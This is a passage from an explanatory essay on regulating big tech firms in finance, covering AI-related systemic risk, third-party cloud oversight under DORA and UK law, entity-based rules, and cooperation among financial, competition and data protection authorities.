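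Unlike a data centre, an AI model can also do damage without breaking down. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the features of AI that could make finance less stable by importance. The difficulty of monitoring AI is first, concentration, with its single points of failure, is second, and the widespread use of similar models is third. If ten banks score borrowers with the same model and it underrates the risk of restaurant loans, all ten will lend too much to restaurants and won't notice the problem until the loans go bad together.

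Cecchetti and colleagues propose, among other measures, recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements. This fits the kind of harm a shared model can cause, since capital can absorb losses on bad loans that banks approved using the model, even though the proposal at first seems to disagree with Restoy.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, raised a third possibility in a letter to G20 finance ministers dated 28 August 2026. His most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models is their effect on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Attackers can use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster and at lower cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's view that this could undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers".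 On this account, even a bank that buys no AI is exposed, because attackers can use AI against its cloud provider. Seers of Reuters reported that Bailey also warned that many countries have no system for managing the release of such models.

Banks and their suppliers should also prepare to patch software faster, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). But faster patching will leave suppliers less time to test, and the CrowdStrike crash began with an update that reached millions of machines before anyone caught the error.

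### Who oversees the suppliers

Restoy's call for global standards has been partly met. The Basel Committee issued principles for managing third-party risk in December 2025. The FSB has consulted on 12 sound practices for AI, two of which cover cyber, technology and third-party risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Both sets are for financial firms, and neither gives authorities any power over Amazon or Microsoft.

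The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect on 17 January 2025. About 22,000 financial firms must keep an inventory of their technology suppliers, plan how to leave them and assess the risk of relying on too few. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 report, they had designated 19 by November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That first list contained no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though many banks use AI models through the cloud companies on it.

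A designated supplier that doesn't cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with annual sales of €100 billion. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to suspend their use of a supplier, but they would find it hard to do this with a company that most banks can't leave. Direct oversight can make outages less likely and recovery quicker, but it doesn't reduce the number of banks that an outage disrupts at the same time.

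British law is similar, but the Treasury must first designate a supplier as a critical third party. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 then lets the Bank of England and the other financial regulators set rules for the services that supplier provides to the financial sector. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not yet designated any company when Amazon's service failed that October.

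## Group-wide rules and cooperation among authorities

DORA and the British regime let regulators examine the cloud services that a big tech sells to banks. They don't cover how the same company's shop, payment app and loans affect one another. Restoy wants rules for the whole group, and he thinks financial authorities can't manage them alone, because much of the problem lies outside their remit. The same customer records can matter to a financial supervisor worried about bad loans, a competition authority worried about dominance and a data protection authority worried about privacy.

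### The argument over "same activity, same regulation"

On 16 June 2021 Restoy spoke to the European Parliament's working group on financial technology about the slogan he had questioned in Washington two years earlier. Banks liked it because their payment subsidiaries typically have to meet prudential rules (rules meant to keep a firm sound, such as capital requirements) that an independent payment company doesn't have to meet. One of the Spanish bank BBVA's chief economists made the industry's case in an article called *Fintech regulation*, asking for "a level playing field for all providers". Regulators also liked the slogan, because they didn't want firms outside their reach to carry on regulated business.

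The fullest version came from an expert group set up by the European Commission, quoted in Linklaters' *How level should the regulatory playing field be*. The experts pointed out that companies selling the same service could face different rules depending on their type of licence and the country that issued it. They wanted the same rules, including prudential rules, for a bank, a big tech and a start-up.

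Restoy replied that a level playing field is a key aim of regulation but not the overriding one because, as he had also argued in Washington, the risks of an activity depend on who performs it. He saw no reason to treat providers differently on consumer protection or money laundering, but said the written rules in those areas were already largely the same for all of them. He conceded that supervisors may enforce those rules more strictly against banks, partly because different supervisors watch different types of firm. He said organising supervision by task would help.

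Elsewhere he repeated his call from that February for more entity-based rules, since the slogan doesn't cover the risks of combining activities. He also wanted competition rules that apply in advance, because competition authorities mostly judge a company's conduct afterwards, when the damage to a market may be irreversible. Such rules would also address part of the banks' complaint, since they would put new obligations on big techs without removing any from banks.

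Omar Salem, the lawyer who wrote the Linklaters piece, wondered whether the two sides were talking at cross purposes, and to some extent they were. The expert group allowed different rules where activities carry different risks, "whether individually or in combination". A rule that depends on what else a firm does is an entity-based rule, as Borio and colleagues define the term. The two sides still disagree about where to start, since the experts would begin with identical rules and look for reasons to depart from them, while Restoy would begin with the firm, at least where financial stability is at stake.

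### Segregation and inclusion

In October 2022 Ehrentraud and colleagues, including Restoy, outlined possible entity-based rules for big techs. They briefly considered keeping big techs out of regulated finance altogether but rejected this as too intrusive, which left two options.

Segregation would require a big tech to put all its financial businesses under a separate holding company, which would have to meet capital and other requirements for those businesses combined. In the strictest version, the financial side could not use the group's common technology, money could move between the financial and non-financial sides only within limits, and barriers would stop most data sharing. The parent would also have less say over how the financial side is run. Supervisors would find this fairly simple to oversee because they could concentrate on the financial side.

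But the barriers may fail in a crisis, when they matter most. The paper cites two financial groups, British and Commonwealth in Britain and Drexel Burnham Lambert in the United States, whose failures suggested that markets may not treat the parts of a group as separate. Segregation also removes much of the reason for a big tech to offer finance. For example, a strict barrier would prevent Mercado Libre's lending business from seeing merchants' sales. Ehrentraud and colleagues accept that segregation could have much the same effect as a ban.

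Inclusion would allow but regulate the flow of data and technology. It would create a new legal category, the "big tech financial group", and put obligations on the parent company, which can direct both the commercial and the financial side. The subsidiaries would still have to follow the existing rules for banks, insurers or payment firms. This would keep more of the benefits than segregation, but supervisors would have to understand a worldwide business that is mostly not financial. The authors call inclusion more tailored and segregation "simpler and bolder". They don't formally choose between the two, which they say can be combined to some extent, but they develop only inclusion in detail.

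### Which groups, and what they would have to do

A group would qualify if its financial business was significant. Ehrentraud and colleagues would count banking, insurance and investment, other regulated services such as payments, and unregulated ones such as "buy now, pay later" loans as financial business. They suggest that a group should qualify if it meets any one of several thresholds, for example 20% of the group's assets or revenue, or $5 billion of assets.

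The absolute threshold matters a great deal because it can catch large groups in which finance is only a small share of the business. If a group has $400 billion of assets and $10 billion of them are in finance, finance makes up only 2.5% of the group, far below the 20% threshold, but $10 billion is twice the absolute threshold. Measuring revenue as well would help to catch a company that earns fees from a partner bank's loans without holding them, as in an arrangement like Apple Card.

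A company that only sells cloud services to banks would not qualify, however large it was. The paper calls for a separate regime for such suppliers, similar to DORA. The proposal most closely associated with Restoy therefore deals directly with only part of the danger he describes.

The parent of a qualifying group would have duties in four areas.

- **Governance.** It would have to check that directors and senior managers are suitable, limit how far the boards of the parent and its subsidiaries overlap, and identify conflicts of interest. An online shop that wants to sell as much as possible, for example, may push the group's lender to approve too many shoppers. Business between parts of the group should normally take place on the terms that strangers would agree.

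- **Conduct.** It would have to record every arrangement for sharing data between the commercial and financial sides and make sure that users had given informed consent. It would also have to follow rules against favouring its own products or forcing customers to take several together.

- **Operational resilience.** It would have to map which financial services depend on which other parts of the group, rank those links by how much damage a failure would do, and regularly test what happens when shared data or technology becomes unavailable.

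- **Financial soundness.** Capital and liquidity requirements would apply to the whole group only if it already fell into an existing category, such as a financial conglomerate. The authors suggest reviewing those categories so that they also catch a group with a high degree of financial risk, perhaps because it dominates payments or credit scoring.

These duties fit Restoy's diagnosis that the main risks have little to do with solvency. The testing would probably matter more than the maps, because many of the duties are to write things down, and Apple Card went wrong despite a clear contract.

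### Three demands for cooperation

When Restoy called in 2019 for coordination with competition and data protection authorities, he also asked financial authorities to cooperate with their peers abroad, but he didn't say how. In February 2021 he repeated that the range of big techs' business requires several authorities to work together, according to Finadium's *FSI targets bigtechs with call for “entity-based” regulation*.

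That August, Carstens and colleagues gave a concrete reason for authorities to cooperate. European payments law required banks to share payment data with big techs, but European data protection law didn't require big techs to share their own data with banks in a similarly usable form. Someone who looked at only one of these laws could easily miss the imbalance.

Restoy's calls had become three distinct demands by July 2022, when he gave European bank supervisors in Prague a preview of the proposal by Ehrentraud and colleagues.

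Restoy wanted financial supervisors to work with competition and data protection authorities. In his slides, based on the forthcoming paper by Ehrentraud and colleagues, he saw a "strong case for a single supervisor" of the group-wide rules. That supervisor would sign memoranda of understanding with the other authorities, setting out how they would share information and work together.

He also wanted the home country, where the parent is based, to supervise the group as a whole, and host countries to supervise local subsidiaries and keep their own competition and data rules. The supervisors would meet in a college, as they already do for international banks. Ehrentraud and colleagues warn that a college depends heavily on how well the home supervisor engages with the others. If an American company did most of its financial business abroad, for example, the supervisor in charge would come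 from a country with relatively little at stake.

Finally, he wanted international standards for deciding which groups qualify and what they must do. If countries can't agree on these, the paper's second-best option is a regional regime, in which a big tech would have to create a regional parent company and limit that company's dependence on the rest of the group. This would be hard because big techs run their services on shared systems. According to the paper, local faults at Meta and Amazon Web Services in late 2021 disrupted each company's services worldwide.

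None of this establishes who decides when authorities disagree. The paper doesn't specify which authority should become the single supervisor. Under its proposal, competition and data protection authorities would join the college voluntarily, by invitation, and keep their own legal powers, though their views are expected to "figure prominently". In his 2021 speech, Restoy ranked a level playing field below what he called primary goals, but those goals include financial stability, consumer protection and fair competition, so the ranking doesn't help when they conflict with each other. Carstens later said there was no obvious "lead" regulator for such rules, ThePrint reported.

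### An invented example: payment records and loans

Suppose a company runs a payment app and wants to use three years of customers' payment records to decide who gets a $1,000 loan. It plans to make 100,000 loans a year. With three years of records, 3% of borrowers fail to repay. With only one year of records, 4% fail. (All these figures are invented, and a borrower who fails to repay is assumed to repay nothing.)

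| Authority | What it wants | The drawback for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor | The lender uses all three years of records | The company keeps more personal data and a bigger advantage over banks |
| Data protection authority | The lender uses one year of records, and only with consent | Yearly losses rise from $3 million to $4 million |
| Competition authority | The company automatically gives the records to five rival banks | Six firms hold the data instead of one, and customers never asked for this |

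Segregation wouldn't resolve this, because the payment app and the lender would both be on the financial side of the barrier. Inclusion wouldn't either, because the duty to obtain consent that Ehrentraud and colleagues propose covers only data that pass between the commercial and financial sides. Here the company would only have to follow general data protection law.

The financial supervisor and the data protection authority can both accept an arrangement in which the company uses one year of records and the supervisor tells it to lend more cautiously. The competition authority's demand is harder to accommodate, because the company would have to do something the data protection authority forbids. An obvious compromise is to share a customer's records with a bank only when the customer asks. Officials who trust each other might well agree to this, and a memorandum would make agreement easier.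 But if they don't agree, nobody in Restoy's design can impose the compromise, and the dispute goes to the courts or to parliament.

### What authorities have done in practice

China has come closest to segregation. In September 2020 its central bank published rules for companies that control two or more types of financial institution. According to Ehrentraud and colleagues, a company that controls no bank must set up a financial holding company once its institutions hold more than 100 billion yuan in assets or look after more than 500 billion yuan for clients. The holding company has to meet capital requirements, build barriers between its subsidiaries and obtain customers' consent before sharing their data within the financial group, a rule that would cover the hypothetical payment app.

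The Chinese regime also has a clear lead authority, at first the central bank and, since a reorganisation in 2023, the National Financial Regulatory Administration. But its requirements apply only within the financial subgroup, so they don't cover its dealings with the rest of the big tech. The rules also don't explicitly list payment companies among the institutions that count towards having to form a holding company, which is odd because Ant and Tencent dominate payments. The central bank could still order a company to form one if it saw a wider risk. In October 2022 Ant and Tencent were expected to apply for licences but had not yet received them.

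The European Union has adopted the advance competition rules that Restoy supported in 2021, when they were still a proposal. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, may combine personal data and favour their own services, and requires them to let users move their data elsewhere. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The Commission is the main enforcer of the Act, which aims to keep markets open rather than to keep payments running. The Act's official advisory group includes data protection, competition, consumer, telecoms and media regulators, but no financial supervisors.

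Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in 2020, brought together the competition, data protection and communications regulators, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The Bank of England, which is responsible for financial stability, was not a member. The forum helps its members coordinate but can't overrule them.

On 27 March 2026, two of the four regulators, the FCA and the ICO, jointly explained how firms can support vulnerable customers while handling their personal data lawfully, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Joint FCA and ICO statement on regulatory expectations* (2026). A bank that knows a customer is seriously ill can treat that customer better, but health information is also sensitive. The guidance is useful to firms that must follow two sets of rules, and it shows what such cooperation can do. However, it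 didn't concern big techs or require either regulator to give way.

The Financial Stability Institute returned to the subject the same month with *In data we trust* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), which Restoy authorised as chair but didn't write. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed China, the EU, Singapore, Britain and the United States and found that financial supervisors often have no direct mandate over data protection, so they may lack the authority to tell banks how data protection principles apply to AI. For example, a customer may have the right to have personal data erased, but a bank may find it very hard to remove those data from a language model that has already learned from them. Crisanto and colleagues call closer collaboration with data protection authorities "vital" and ask for it to be more structured. They made this request more than six years after Restoy's Washington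 speech, which suggests that this kind of cooperation develops slowly.

### Making big techs share their data

Some economists would rather reduce the big techs' advantage than supervise the companies. De la Mano and Padilla (2019), in *The Pros and Cons of Big Tech Banking*, prefer mandatory data sharing. They fear that big techs will take over the customer relationship and leave banks only to fund the loans. If banks could see the same data, they could compete for the same borrowers. They regard competition law and privacy rules as useful additions that may not be enough alone.

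Restoy partly agrees. In his February 2021 paper he favoured rules for "comprehensive and efficient data-sharing", according to Finadium, and the 2022 proposal would make the parent company responsible for meeting any such obligation. But he treats sharing as one duty among many. This seems right, because sharing would slow the data-network-activities loop but would not make a payment app less likely to break down. It would help in an outage only if it had already led customers to use several providers. The direction of sharing also matters, as the European imbalance between banks and big techs shows.

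### Zingales's case for international rules

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, goes further in *Regulating big tech* (2022), a paper for a BIS conference. He argues that network effects belong to an industry and need not belong to any one firm. People want a telephone because other people have one, but the US government made the networks connect, so callers don't care which company the others use. Zingales would make digital platforms connect in the same way. A customer of one payment app could then pay a shop that uses another, and an app's small lead would no longer grow just because shops and shoppers follow each other.

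Zingales also suggests opening a company's data to everyone after a short period, much as an invention becomes free to use when its patent expires. People who wanted to keep their data out would pay a fee. This would help competition a lot, but it is hard to reconcile with the view of Carstens and colleagues that privacy has features of a basic right. Zingales also admits that removing names isn't enough to protect people, since a researcher could probably find him in an anonymous dataset by looking for the one household in his neighbourhood that spends heavily on flights to Italy.

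Zingales's political argument is a more serious challenge to Restoy. He expects governments to protect their own big techs, which bring in profits, information and influence abroad. Most big techs are American or Chinese, while almost every other country has only customers to defend. Effective rules will therefore have to come from international pressure, perhaps with the EU and India using access to their markets as leverage.

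Under Restoy's preferred design, the home country would supervise the parent company. If Zingales is right, this gives the leading role to the authorities least likely to use it. China did act against its own companies, but Zingales interprets this as the government taking control of big techs before they became too powerful, and thinks this remedy may be worse than the problem. International agreement may be just as hard to reach. In *Big techs in finance*, Boissay, Ehlers and colleagues point out that societies differ in how much privacy they would give up for efficiency, and conclude that countries need to coordinate more. But the same differences make a common standard harder to write.

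The regional regime that Restoy and his co-authors rank second may therefore be more realistic. A region could impose it without the consent of the US or China if its market is too large for a big tech to abandon. The Digital Markets Act shows that the EU can impose rules of this kind on foreign companies, at least in competition policy.
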